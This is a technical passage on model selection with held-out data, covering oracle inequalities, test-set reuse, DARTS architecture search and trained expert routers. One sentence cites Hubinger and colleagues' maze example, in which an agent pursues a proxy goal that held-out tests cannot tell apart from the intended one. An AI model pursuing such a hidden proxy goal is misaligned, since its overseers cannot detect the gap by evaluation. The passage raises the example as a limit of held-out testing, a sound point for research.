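How far a selector can overfit held-out data depends on how many options it has. *Super Learner* (van der Laan, Polley and Hubbard, 2007) provided a mathematical guarantee for stacking, which is also called super learning after the paper. The discrete form picks one component, and the ensemble form combines several.

The guarantee compares the discrete form with an oracle, an imaginary selector that knows the true distribution of the data and picks the best of the $K$ candidates. Let $d$ be a candidate's excess risk, meaning its expected loss on new data minus that of the best possible predictor. If $\hat k$ is the candidate with the lowest cross-validated loss and $\tilde k$ is the oracle's choice, then for every $\lambda>0$

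$$\mathbb{E}\,d(\hat k)\;\le\;(1+2\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\,d(\tilde k)+2C(\lambda)\,\frac{1+\log K}{np}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, $p$ is the fraction of them in each validation fold, and $C(\lambda)$ doesn't depend on $n$ or $K$. When all candidates take the same compute to run, the difference between the two excess risks is the selection regret, so the inequality bounds the expected regret.

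It assumes that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, that the loss has an upper limit, and that the variance of a candidate's excess loss is at most a constant times its mean. The last assumption holds for squared error when outputs and predictions are bounded. *Oracle Inequalities for Multi-fold Cross Validation* (van der Vaart, Dudoit and van der Laan, 2006) shows that without the last assumption, the remainder shrinks more slowly, at a rate of $\sqrt{\log K/n}$ for bounded losses. The paper's proof needs a substantial share of the data in each validation fold, so it doesn't cover leaving out one example at a time.

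The remainder term grows logarithmically with the number of candidates. Going from 10 candidates to a million multiplies it by about 4.5, and 4.5 times as much data cancels the increase. For a loss between 0 and 1, the average over $m$ held-out examples differs from a fixed candidate's true risk by more than $t$ with probability at most $2e^{-2mt^2}$. The probability that this happens to any of $K$ candidates is at most $K$ times that bound, and a slightly larger $t$ cancels the factor of $K$. With 10,000 held-out examples, the measured accuracy of one model is within 1.4 percentage points of the truth with 95% probability. For 1,000 models to all be within the margin with the same probability, the margin must be 2.3 points.

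Combination weights can take infinitely many values, so van der Laan and colleagues apply the theorem to a fine grid of them, which gives a remainder of order $\log n/n$. *Three Routes to One Answer* (2026) states that the Super Learner matches the oracle in the limit when the oracle's excess risk $r_n$ shrinks slowly enough that $nr_n/\log n\to\infty$. The 2007 paper has this ratio going to zero instead, but its own inequality supports only the 2026 condition.

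The same counting gives a rough estimate of how much held-out data a large router would need. A matrix with 128 rows of 2,048 numbers, each stored in 8 bits, has $256^{262{,}144}$ possible settings, so $\log K$ is about 1.45 million. The remainder would be small only with many millions of held-out tokens. This is a crude worst case because most of those settings are nearly equivalent to others, but a guarantee that is strong for choosing among ten models can still be weak for a router.

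### What the guarantee leaves out

The oracle can only choose from the candidates it is given, so matching it still gives a poor result if they are all poor. The inequality also holds only on average over possible datasets, so the choice made on any one dataset can be worse.

The assumption that new data comes from the same distribution is a more serious limit for proxy selection. Held-out data can reveal a component that succeeds only on its own training examples, but not a proxy that works equally well on the held-out examples. In Hubinger and colleagues' maze example, an agent that seeks red things and an agent that seeks doors would score the same on any number of held-out mazes with red doors.

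Even a small shift can make the measured loss misleading. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) built new test sets for the image-classification benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so a selector using the old test sets would still have chosen well. The oracle inequality doesn't guarantee a stable ranking, and a shift that affected some models much more than others could reverse it.

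### Using the same held-out data repeatedly

The probability argument assumes that the $K$ candidates were chosen before anyone looked at the held-out data. If earlier scores influence the choice of later candidates, those candidates are no longer independent of that data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) showed how much this dependence can matter.

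The experiment used 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip. No classifier can be right more than 50% of the time on new data of this kind. A simulated analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least $1/\sqrt n=0.01$ in size, which is one standard deviation. The classifier then predicted the label by a vote of the 500 kept attributes with the strongest training correlations. Its accuracy was over 63% on both the training and held-out data.

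A short calculation reproduces this figure. An attribute passes both checks by luck about 5% of the time, so about 500 of the 10,000 survive. Among survivors, the average held-out correlation is about 0.015 in the direction of the vote, instead of zero. Over 500 votes this adds up to 7.6, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{500}\approx 22.4$. A normal variable with that mean and standard deviation has the right sign 63% of the time.

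Picking the best of the 10,000 attributes by held-out score would have given an apparent accuracy of only about 52%. The error was larger because the analyst combined many small chance correlations in the held-out set. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) states that, in the worst case, the accuracy gained this way after $i$ queries to a test set of size $N$ grows like $\sqrt{i/N}$. For a list fixed in advance, the error grows only like $\sqrt{\log i/N}$.

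Dwork and colleagues' remedy, the Thresholdout algorithm, limits what each query reveals about the held-out set. The analyst submits a function, such as a classifier's accuracy on an example, and Thresholdout compares its average on the training and held-out sets. If the two averages differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training average, so the analyst learns only that the held-out average is close to it. Otherwise it returns the held-out average with noise added and uses one unit of a budget $B$. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

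Ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors, a held-out set of $\sqrt{B}\,\log(m)/\tau^2$ examples is enough to keep all the answers within $\tau$ of the truth with high probability, where $m$ is the number of queries. The analyst can therefore make very many queries, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout kept the analyst from overfitting the held-out set. When 20 of the attributes carried a weak signal, the analyst could still find a good classifier. These runs used less noise than the proof requires.

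### Overfitting measured in practice

In practice, people who use held-out data rarely overfit to it as badly as Dwork and colleagues' analyst. An earlier paper from the same group, *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), had cited competitions on the website Kaggle as clear evidence of overfitting through reuse. Kaggle scores submissions on a public part of the test set during a competition and on a private part for the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions and found little difference, even with up to 35,000 submissions. Among the best submissions, where overfitting should be strongest, the effect was typically below one percentage point of accuracy.

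The exceptions mostly had tiny test sets, or test sets whose public and private parts came from different distributions. One competition had a public test set of 90 examples, and another drew all its data from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples as protection.

Recht and colleagues' new test sets also suggest that reusing a test set does little harm. The researchers split the fall in accuracy on the new sets into overfitting to the old test set, a difference between the old and new distributions, and sampling error. Each point that models gained on the old test set came with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. If overfitting were the main cause of the fall, later models, which researchers had tuned against more past results, should have gained less on the new data than on the old. A harder distribution explains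 the fall better. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) gives one reason why reuse does so little harm, which is that a test set with many classes is harder to overfit.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models for *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. For each of 40 pairs of architecture and benchmark, they did 30 runs, each trying 30 random training settings, and picked the best setting by either validation or test accuracy. Picking by test accuracy instead of validation accuracy raised the reported result by 0.08 to 0.18 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by up to 2.8 points on a small language task. In 35 of the 40 pairs, the increase was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. When they picked settings by test accuracy for every architecture, the top-ranked architecture stayed the same on all five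 benchmarks.

Uneven access to the test set was more harmful. When only one architecture was tuned on the test set, it overtook at least one better-ranked architecture in 18 of the 40 cases. A selector could likewise favor worse components over better ones if some had been trained on the supposedly held-out data and others had not.

Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that random search is a weak test of repeated use. Their 30 settings did not depend on earlier scores, so the logarithmic rule applies and predicts a small effect. Methods that learn from earlier scores may overfit more, though not always. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that in about 60% of tuning runs, further tuning on validation data never left the chosen settings worse on test data than an earlier choice.

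Kaggle competitors adapted to their scores, which makes them the better comparison for a learned selector. But they received one number per submission, whereas gradient descent on held-out data corrects every parameter of the selector at every step. This uses far more information about the held-out set, so the small effects on Kaggle are only partly reassuring. Stacking also finishes fitting its components before scoring them, while gates and components that are trained together keep changing.

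## Architecture gates trained on validation loss

Architecture search looks for a good network design automatically. Differentiable architecture search trains gates on the held-out objective while the components they weight are also training. *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) greatly reduced the computation this search needs by putting all the candidate operations into one large network and training gates to weight their outputs.

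The network is a stack of copies of a small building block, called a cell, in which edges connect a few nodes. Each edge has eight candidate operations. Some are convolutions, which apply learned filters to small patches of the image. Others have nothing to learn, such as pooling, which summarises neighbouring values, and the skip connection, which passes its input on unchanged. During the search, every edge computes a weighted sum of all its operations:

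$$\bar o(x)=\sum_{o}p_o\,o(x),\qquad p_o=\frac{e^{\alpha_o}}{\sum_{o'}e^{\alpha_{o'}}}.$$

DARTS runs every operation, so every gate score $\alpha_o$ gets a gradient, whereas a top-$k$ router gets no information about how the options it skips would have performed. At the end of the search, DARTS keeps two incoming edges per node and one operation per edge, choosing those with the largest gate weights. It then discards the trained network weights and trains a larger network of these cells from scratch.

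### The two-level problem

Liu and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 training images in half. The operations' weights $w$ train on one half and the gates on the other:

$$\min_{\alpha}\;L_{\text{val}}(w^*(\alpha),\alpha)\quad\text{where}\quad w^*(\alpha)=\arg\min_w L_{\text{train}}(w,\alpha).$$

Solving this exactly would mean retraining the whole network after every change to the gates. DARTS replaces $w^*(\alpha)$ with the result of a single training step, $w'=w-\xi\nabla_wL_{\text{train}}(w,\alpha)$, where $\xi$ is the step size. The chain rule then gives the gradient for the gates:

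$$\nabla_\alpha L_{\text{val}}(w',\alpha)-\xi\,\nabla^2_{\alpha,w}L_{\text{train}}(w,\alpha)\,\nabla_{w'}L_{\text{val}}(w',\alpha).$$

The left-hand term is the direct effect of the gates on the held-out loss, with the weights held fixed. The other term is the indirect effect, since changing the gates changes the next training step, which changes the held-out loss. DARTS estimates the indirect effect by moving the weights slightly in both directions along $\nabla_{w'}L_{\text{val}}$ and comparing the gate gradients of the training loss at the two points. The first-order version, which takes less compute, sets $\xi=0$. This drops the indirect effect, so the gates train as if changing them had no effect on the weights.

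Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with one gate and one weight:

$$L_{\text{val}}=\alpha w-2\alpha+1,\qquad L_{\text{train}}=(w-\alpha)^2.$$

Training always brings $w$ to $\alpha$, so the true objective is $(\alpha-1)^2$ and the best gate value is 1. The first-order gradient is $w-2$, which is zero only at $w=\alpha=2$, where the held-out loss is 1 instead of 0. With the second-order term, the gate settles at $2/(1+2\xi)$. This gives the correct value of 1 for $\xi=0.5$, but 1.90 for $\xi=0.025$, the rate at which the weights start training in DARTS, so a single small step can leave most of the error in place.

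On CIFAR-10, the selected architectures had these test errors after retraining:

| Search method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Random search | 3.29% ± 0.15 |
| DARTS, first-order | 3.00% ± 0.14 |
| DARTS, second-order | 2.76% ± 0.09 |
| Gates and weights on pooled data, updated in turn | 4.16% ± 0.16 |
| Gates and weights on pooled data, updated together | 3.56% ± 0.10 |

The random baseline is the best of 24 sampled architectures, and finding it took four GPU days, the same as the second-order search. Pooling the data gave both the gates and the weights twice as many images to learn from, but the results were worse than random search. Liu and colleagues suggest that the gates overfitted the training data. This result is the original evidence for holding data out, but later experiments contradict it.

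### Skip connections take over

In *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019) ran DARTS on four reduced sets of operations, S1 to S4, and three image datasets. S1 has two preselected operations per edge. S2 has a convolution and a skip connection, and S3 adds an operation that outputs zeros. S4 has a convolution and an operation that replaces its input with random noise.

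These searches should have been easier than the original one, but in S1 to S3 DARTS mostly selected skip connections. In S4, it selected noise for five of the eight operations in the main CIFAR-10 cell. A random search that reused the weights of one shared network found better architectures in nine of the 12 cases, all except the three with noise.

The search network's validation error converged normally in every case, so the held-out loss did not reveal the problem. Zela and colleagues also built a space with only 81 architectures and evaluated all of them in advance, so they could compare each architecture DARTS chose with the best one. DARTS came close to the best architecture, then moved away from it after about epoch 40, even though the validation error did not get worse.

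The held-out loss can be misleading, as a test on disparity estimation (measuring how far objects shift between two camera views) shows. Without data augmentation (random changes to the training images), the search network had a validation error of 4.49, and the selected architecture had a test error of 3.83 after retraining. With the strongest augmentation, the validation error rose to 7.45, but the test error fell to 2.33.

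This is proxy selection, as this report defines it, by a selector that was never trained on its components' training data. The external objective is the retrained network's performance, and the search network's held-out loss is only a proxy for it.

### Overfitted weights

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *DARTS+*, argue that skip connections lower the held-out loss because the weights overfit. In their searches, training accuracy reached 99%, while validation accuracy was only 88% on CIFAR-10 and 60% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. In their account, the early cells still produce features that work on new images, but later convolutions fit the training images too closely. A skip connection carries the early features past those convolutions.

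When cells at different depths could have different designs, the search selected mostly convolutions for the first cells and mostly skip connections for the last ones. Standard DARTS uses one design at all depths, so the last cells' tendency toward skip connections can spread to the whole network.

Their remedy is to stop the search once a cell has two skip connections. On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, this reduced test error from 46.1% to 28.3%. But the rule depends on the designers' judgement of how many skip connections are good. An alternative rule stops the search when the ranking of the learned operations has stayed the same for ten epochs. It reached a test error of 27.6% on Tiny-ImageNet but worked poorly elsewhere.

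In *Delve into the Performance Degradation of Differentiable Architecture Search*, Zhang and Ding (2021) compared the skip-connection rule with the ranking rule on NAS-Bench-201, a table of 15,625 cells with known accuracies. The selected cells averaged 93.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the skip-connection rule and 67.8% with the ranking rule.

Zhang and Ding's other experiments support the overfitting account. When they trained the weights alone for 100 epochs first, the selected cells still got worse almost as soon as the gates started to train, even though the gates should have had better components to select from. By default, the learning rate is 0.025 for the weights and 0.0003 for the gates. Swapping the two rates raised accuracy from 54.3% to 93.0%. But random search reached 93.7% on the same benchmark, so the swap greatly improved DARTS's accuracy without showing that its gates select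 well.

Zela and colleagues got a similar benefit from regularising the weights more strongly, which limits overfitting. They ran several searches with different regularisation strengths, retrained each resulting architecture briefly and kept the one that did best on validation data. With a penalty on large weights, this method reduced the CIFAR-10 test error in S4 from 7.20% to 3.56%. In the original search space, it made little difference on CIFAR-10, the dataset DARTS was developed for (2.95% against 2.91%), but it reduced the error on CIFAR-100 from 20.6% to 18.0%.

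Another explanation is that the gates overfit the validation images. Zela and colleagues suggest this for the space with 81 architectures. But DARTS has only 224 gate scores (two cell designs, each with 14 edges and eight operations per edge), compared with 25,000 held-out images. Zhang and Ding found that penalising large gate scores five and ten times as strongly as usual did not prevent the collapse, but removing the skip connection from the candidate operations did. A direct test would be to run the unchanged search network on a third set of images. If its loss there stayed close to the validation loss, the gates would not have overfitted. The test errors that rise during a search come from retrained networks, so they can't show whether the gates overfitted.

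### Sharp minima

Zela and colleagues also looked at the curvature of the validation loss. If $H$ is its matrix of second derivatives with respect to the gates, then moving the gates a small distance $\delta$ from a minimum raises the loss by about

$$\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta\;\le\;\tfrac12\,\lambda_{\max}\|\delta\|^2,$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $H$. DARTS makes such a move at the end of the search, when it replaces each mixture with a single operation. The move isn't small, so the formula is only a guide, but when curvature was low, Zela and colleagues never saw a large drop in accuracy at this step.

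Across 24 architectures in S1, the correlation between curvature and test error was 0.867. Stopping the search at a rapid rise in curvature reduced the average test error on CIFAR-10 from 4.66% to 3.05% in S1 and from 6.95% to 4.17% in S4.

Later results suggest that curvature is a symptom in some settings and not a general cause. *Noisy Differentiable Architecture Search* (2020) reports that curvature grew during the search even though the selected architectures remained good. In *DARTS without a Validation Set*, Fil, Ru and colleagues (2021) found the opposite of the predicted relationship in one search space, where standard DARTS improved as curvature rose, while their own method got worse as curvature fell. In Zhang and Ding's tests on NAS-Bench-201, the curvature rule gave unstable results, averaging 88.2% accuracy with a standard deviation of 11.4 points.

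### Gate size and the effect of removal

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS*, questioned DARTS's assumption that, once the search network is trained, the operation with the largest gate weight is the best. They fixed an edge to one operation at a time, retrained the rest of the network, and measured its accuracy. In the S2 search space, the skip connection had the larger gate weight on 12 of 14 edges, but the convolution gave higher accuracy on half of the edges.

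They also explain why a healthy search network would give skip connections large weights. Swapping edges within its cells reduced accuracy only from 88.4% to 81.1%, whereas swapping layers in a network without skip connections reduced it from 92.7% to 9.8%. This suggests that all the edges in a cell refine an estimate of the same ideal output $m^*$.

Let $x$ be the input to an edge and $c$ the output of its convolution. If their errors are uncorrelated, the gate weight that minimises the variance of the combined error is

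$$p_{\text{skip}}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(c-m^*)}{\mathrm{Var}(x-m^*)+\mathrm{Var}(c-m^*)}.$$

With error variances of 0.2 for the input and 0.6 for the convolution, the skip connection gets a weight of 0.75. The convolution still helps, because the mixture has an error variance of 0.15, lower than the input's 0.2. As the network improves, the inputs get closer to $m^*$ and the skip weights grow.

The input is a good estimate only because convolutions on earlier edges have refined it. If every edge keeps its skip connection, no convolutions are left to refine it. A gate weight that is right for one edge in the mixture can therefore lead to a bad choice when all the edges change at once. But this argument doesn't cover S4, because random noise is a poor estimate of $m^*$ and should get a small weight.

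Wang and colleagues replaced gate size with a measured effect. Their method picks an edge at random, removes each operation in turn, and records the search network's validation accuracy. It keeps the operation whose removal does the most damage, trains the remaining network for a few epochs, and goes on to another edge. They also tried the method on search networks whose gates had stayed equal throughout training. The figures are test errors on CIFAR-10:

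| Search space | Largest gate | Largest removal effect | Largest removal effect, gates never trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original DARTS space | 3.00% | 2.61% | 2.87% |
| S1 | 3.84% | 3.50% | 2.86% |
| S2 | 4.85% | 2.79% | 2.59% |
| S3 | 3.34% | 2.49% | 2.52% |
| S4 | 7.20% | 2.64% | 2.58% |
| NAS-Bench-201 | 45.7% | 11.89% | 6.20% |

When Wang and colleagues fixed edges one at a time with training in between, but still chose by gate size, the error in the original space was 2.85%. The removal test therefore contributes to the gain beyond any effect of fixing edges gradually.

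The last column gives the strongest evidence against DARTS. Gates trained on held-out loss added little in most spaces and made results worse in two, S1 and NAS-Bench-201. Held-out data was more useful for comparing operations that had already trained than for adjusting gates while the operations were still changing. Comparing trained operations is closer to stacking, although the operations are not completely fixed because they train briefly between choices.

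Choosing operations by the effect of removing them still gave an error of 11.89% on NAS-Bench-201, far from the best possible 5.63%, so training the gates had apparently also damaged the search network itself. In the variance example, removing the skip connection would also do more harm than removing the convolution (error variance 0.6 against 0.2). The method probably gives different answers because it measures the effect on the whole network, where a cell's input can reach later nodes by other paths.

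### Gates trained without held-out data

Hou and Jin (2020), in *Single-level Optimization For Differential Architecture Search*, found that removing the held-out loss improved the selection. They argue that the two-level method is biased against operations with learned weights, which start out random and so do worse than a skip connection at first. In Liu and colleagues' runs on pooled data, removing the held-out loss made the selection worse, as expected if that loss protects the gates from operations that memorise.

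Treat a learned operation as a matrix $W$ with gate weight $p$. For a batch of images, let $G$ be the average product of the loss gradient at the edge's output and the transposed input. After one weight step of size $\eta$, the gradient on the gate weight is approximately

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{val}}}{\partial p}\approx\langle G_{\text{val}},W\rangle-\eta\,p\,\langle G_{\text{val}},G_{\text{train}}\rangle,$$

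where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. If both batches are the same, the last product is a sum of squares, so the weight step always favours the learned operation. For different batches, Hou and Jin measured values close to zero.

The missing credit, which they call a bias, is largely credit for fitting the same images that the gate is then judged on. A held-out set is meant to withhold that credit. The formula also assumes that the weights change before the gate does, but Hou and Jin's method updates both at once, so the formula doesn't fully explain their results.

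They ran both methods on NAS-Bench-201 with three learning rates for the weights. The figures are CIFAR-10 test accuracies:

| Training | Rate 0.001 | Rate 0.005 | Rate 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level, separate data | 91.5% | 61.9% | 85.0% |
| Single-level, same batch | 94.4% | 94.3% | 86.6% |

At the middle rate, using different batches from the same dataset gave 84.3%. Single-level training did better at every rate, but lowering the rate shrank the gap from 32 points to 3. The collapse therefore requires fast-learning weights as well as separate data, as Zhang and Ding's swap suggests.

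NAS-Bench-201 is an easy test for a selector that favours learned operations. In Zhang and Ding's experiments, another search method, DrNAS, always ended with 3×3 convolutions on at least five of the six edges and reached 93.7% accuracy. A rule that always picked this convolution would have done about as well without using any data.

Hou and Jin also searched directly on ImageNet, where single-level training found architectures with an average accuracy of 76.4%, compared with 74.0% for two-level training. The single-level architectures had more parameters (6.6 million against 5.5 million), which may account for some of the gain. ImageNet also has over a million images, so memorisation is probably a smaller problem there than on CIFAR-10.

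Fil and colleagues provide a better test because they used search spaces where different choices work best. They trained the gates on the sum of the training losses over 100 steps, which favours architectures that learn quickly. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 92.7% on NAS-Bench-201, but fell from 93.4% to 87.9% in a NAS-Bench-1Shot1 search space without skip connections.

Both methods selected mostly 3×3 convolutions in the second space, but the gates trained on training loss arranged them in deeper cells, which performed worse there. Dropping the held-out set therefore removed one bias but exposed another, toward deeper cells. The difference was small in the original DARTS space, where the gates trained on training loss had an error of 2.73%, compared with 3.00% for first-order DARTS.

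Xue, Qi and Xin (2022), in *RARTS*, keep the data split but train two copies of the weights, $w$ and $y$, which share one set of gates:

$$L_{\text{val}}(y,\alpha)+\lambda L_{\text{train}}(w,\alpha)+\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|y-w\|^2.$$

The reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 is higher than that of second-order DARTS, with 60% less computation. Each copy trains on the same half of the data that it uses to score the gates, so this isn't a strict held-out design, though it looks like one. Held-out information can enter only through the last term, which pulls the two copies together. If $\beta$ is very large, the copies become identical and the method turns into joint training on all the data. Its success is therefore further evidence that a good search doesn't need a strict separation of the data.

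### A correct answer to the wrong question

The competing diagnoses are mostly compatible. The weights overfit, so learned operations become less useful on held-out images. The gates therefore shift towards skip connections, and choosing the largest gate then produces a poor architecture. The evidence is weakest for the claim that the gates overfit to the validation images.

On this account, the held-out loss correctly measures how useful an operation is with its current weights. If a convolution has memorised its training images, a skip connection may be the better choice for that network. But DARTS discards those weights, and the same type of convolution may work well after retraining in a new network. Its current usefulness is therefore only a proxy for its value in the final design.

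The final network is also deeper, with 20 cells instead of eight. Fil and colleagues' method selected no skip connections when it searched with eight cells but a moderate number when it searched with 20. Held-out data cannot correct for differences between the search network and the final network.

Held-out data corrects for components that look good because they have memorised their training data, as long as those components stay in use. It doesn't measure how they would perform after retraining, in a different network, or without the other components in the mixture.

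### From architecture gates to routers and data mixtures

The two-level formulation remains popular. Shukla, Sinha and Hamid (2026) survey the field in *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* and conclude that methods based on two-level theory are generally more accurate and efficient than methods that sample architectures. They favour updating gates and weights together while keeping the weights optimal for the current gates, an approach they are working on themselves. This approach addresses the crude one-step approximation, but an exact solution would still optimise the held-out loss of the search network.

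The survey also discusses a gap in the definition, which is that the weights that minimise the training loss may not be unique. Two settings of the weights could both reach zero training loss but have held-out losses of 0.2 and 0.9, so the held-out loss for a given choice of gates depends on which setting training finds. An optimistic version of the problem uses the better setting and a pessimistic version uses the worse one. In practice, the learning rate and other training details determine which setting training finds, which may be one reason why DARTS is so sensitive to them.

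An expert router would avoid some of these problems. It keeps its experts after training and uses the same selection rule throughout, so the held-out loss would measure the deployed system. A first-order version would update the experts on some batches and the router on others. The router's gradient would have the same form as in joint training, so unselected experts would still get no signal. The gain would probably be small unless training repeats data.

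The second-order term would add information that joint training lacks. Sending a token to an expert also trains that expert, and this term estimates whether that update helps on held-out tokens. But a router for 128 experts can have over 1,000 times as many parameters as the gates in DARTS, so it could overfit the held-out data much more easily.

The same formula applies to data-mixing weights, which determine how much each source of text contributes to training. If the training loss is $\sum_d\alpha_dL_d(w)$, the mixing weights don't appear in the held-out loss at all. The direct term is therefore zero, and the whole gradient comes from the second-order term:

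$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{val}}(w')}{\partial\alpha_d}=-\xi\,\nabla L_d(w)\cdot\nabla L_{\text{val}}(w').$$

A source gains weight if a training step on it would also reduce the held-out loss. A first-order method would not learn these weights. The one-step version does not increase the weight of text that becomes useful only after many further steps.

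## Routers trained on their own labels

DARTS trained its gates while the operations they weighted were still learning, and the gates' only training signal was the loss of the whole network. A router can avoid both problems if engineers train the components first, or separately from each other, and then train the router as an ordinary classifier on examples labeled with the component that should handle them.

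The selection regret of such a router has two parts. If $S$ is the router's choice and $S^{*}$ is the labelled one, then

$$R(S)=\underbrace{L(S)-L(S^{*})}_{\text{imitation error}}+\underbrace{L(S^{*})-\min_{S'}L(S')}_{\text{label error}}.$$

A router can reproduce its labels perfectly and still select badly, because the labels are also a proxy for good selection. But people can inspect the labels, and they can measure the router's errors in predicting them separately from errors in the labels themselves. Joint training doesn't allow this because it gives the router no explicit target to inspect.

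### Labels from the data source

The simplest label is the dataset an example comes from. DEMix (2021) gives a language model a separate expert for each domain of text and uses a training document's known domain to pick the expert. Branch-Train-MiX (2024) trains whole models on different datasets, turns their feed-forward layers into the experts of one mixture, and then trains the mixture and a new router on all the data. The experts start out specialised, but the router learns from the task loss as usual, so it still gets no signal from experts that don't run.

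*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) removed the joint step so that organisations could contribute experts without sharing their data. Each data owner starts from the same public model and builds a mixture of two experts, the public feed-forward layer and a copy of it. The owner trains only the copy and its router row on its own data, while the public expert and the attention layers stay frozen. Without this frozen anchor, the experts drifted too far apart to merge well.

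An expert's router row starts as the average embedding of a sample $D_i'$ of the owner's documents,

$$r_i=\frac{1}{|D_i'|}\sum_{d\in D_i'}\phi(d),$$

where $\phi$ is an existing model that turns a document into a vector. The row then trains together with its expert, while the public expert's row stays fixed. To merge the experts, Shi and colleagues stack all the rows into one matrix. Deleting an expert and its row removes that owner's data from the model without retraining.

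This design separates the owners from one another but not each router row from its expert. No row trains on another owner's text, so the data source acts as the label and the private experts never compete during training. A token might score 2.0 for the code expert, 2.3 for the mathematics expert and 1.5 for the public expert. Training compared each private expert only with the public one, so the difference between 2.0 and 2.3 has no learned meaning.

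Shi and colleagues therefore add a negative bias $b_i$ and require $r_i\cdot x+b_i>r_{\text{pub}}\cdot x$. With a bias of −0.6 for both, the code expert would now lose to the public one and the mathematics expert would still win. The bias makes private experts harder to select, but it does not provide the missing comparison between them. An optional step provides it by training the merged router on public documents that the owners pick out as similar to their own data.

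Shi and colleagues tested the method with seven datasets, including news, code and Reddit posts, on 31 tasks. The merged model improved on the public model by 41% on average and on earlier merging methods by 10.1%. It also did better than a standard mixture of experts trained jointly with access to all the data and the same training compute. However, the two models differed in how their experts were trained as well as in their routers, so the router may not explain the improvement.

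### Labels from clusters

Where the data has no useful source labels, an algorithm can look for groups. Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues (2025), in *GradientSpace*, group examples by how they would change the model. They fine-tune a LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen model, on 5% of the data. They then compute the gradient $g_i$ of each example's loss with respect to the adapter and sort the gradients into clusters with centres $c_k$. The label is the cluster whose centre points in the most similar direction:

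$$k_i=\arg\max_k\frac{g_i\cdot c_k}{\|g_i\|\,\|c_k\|}.$$

A small training step of size $\eta$ along $c_k$ changes the loss on example $i$ by about $-\eta\,g_i\cdot c_k$. If the centres have equal length, the label therefore picks the cluster whose average update would reduce this loss most. This is a prediction, made before the experts exist.

One copy of the adapter then trains on each cluster. The router is a frozen text encoder with a single trained layer on top, and it learns to predict $k_i$ from the prompt. The table gives accuracies with Llama-2-7B, where the mixed data covers finance, stories, code and mathematics:

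| Method | Mixed data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter for all data | 48.1% | 47.6% | 28.4% |
| Random clusters | 38.3% | 35.4% | 24.3% |
| Clusters of text embeddings | 53.3% | 53.1% | 32.9% |
| ELREA (clusters of compressed gradients) | 56.2% | 52.4% | 41.8% |
| GradientSpace | 59.1% | 54.7% | 46.8% |

ELREA is an earlier method that averages the predictions of several experts instead of choosing one.

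None of these methods trains its router on the task loss, so the table can't show whether training on labels works better than joint training. The random clusters are also a weak test of routing, because experts trained on random shares of the data should be nearly interchangeable. Their low scores probably reflect how little data each expert saw.

The router reached 99.4% accuracy, apparently measured as agreement with the cluster labels, so its imitation error must be small. This is a little surprising because the router receives only the prompt, while a gradient also depends on the answer. Sridharan and colleagues also found almost no correlation between text similarity and gradient similarity in 500 sentence pairs. Still, most of the information in the gradients seems to be recoverable from the prompt, at least on the training data.

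Once the experts have trained, the expert for an example's cluster may no longer be the one that handles that example best, which would make the example's label wrong. How often this happens is unknown, but running a sample of examples through every expert would measure it.

### Labels from output size

When the experts already exist, a label can describe what they do. Vincenti, Jazbec and Xia (2025), in *Dynamic Mixture-of-Experts for Visual Autoregressive Model*, split the feed-forward layers of a trained image generator into 32 experts each and train a router $R$ to predict the size of each expert's output:

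$$\mathcal{L}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(R(x)_i-\|E_i(x)\|\right)^2.$$

The model then runs only the experts whose predicted size is at least a set fraction of the largest. This reduced computation by 19% and kept a standard measure of image quality within 1% of the original.

Output size is a reasonable proxy here because the experts are pieces of one layer and their outputs add up, so leaving some out changes the layer's output by at most the sum of their sizes. This reasoning fails for experts that are alternatives to each other, since an expert with a large output can be badly wrong. It also assumes that the original layer is the right standard, just as training indexers with a KL loss uses dense attention as the standard.

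### Tokens that need an expert

A label comes closer to the external objective if it records whether a component improved the prediction. *CPR for LLMs* (Ki, Nam and colleagues, 2026) applies this to the choice between two frozen language models, a base model and an expert fine-tuned from it on mathematics or medicine. Fine-tuning helps in the chosen subject but damages general ability, so the aim is to call the expert only where it helps.

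Both models read the correct text up to each token $x_t$ of the fine-tuning data and predict that token. Let $b_t$ be 1 if the base model's top prediction is correct and 0 if it is not, and let $e_t$ be the same for the expert. The label is

$$z_t=1-b_t\quad\text{wherever }b_t+e_t\ge 1.$$

Tokens that both models get wrong have no label. Tokens labelled 1, where only the expert is right, are the critical points. Because they are rare, training gives them extra weight equal to the square root of the ratio of 0 labels to 1 labels. The router is a small network that reads the base model's last hidden state and a summary of the question. It outputs the probability that the expert is needed, which the system smooths over time. The system uses only the base model when this probability is below 0.35, only the expert when it is above 0.65, and a blend of their predictions in between. The expert runs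 on about a third of tokens.

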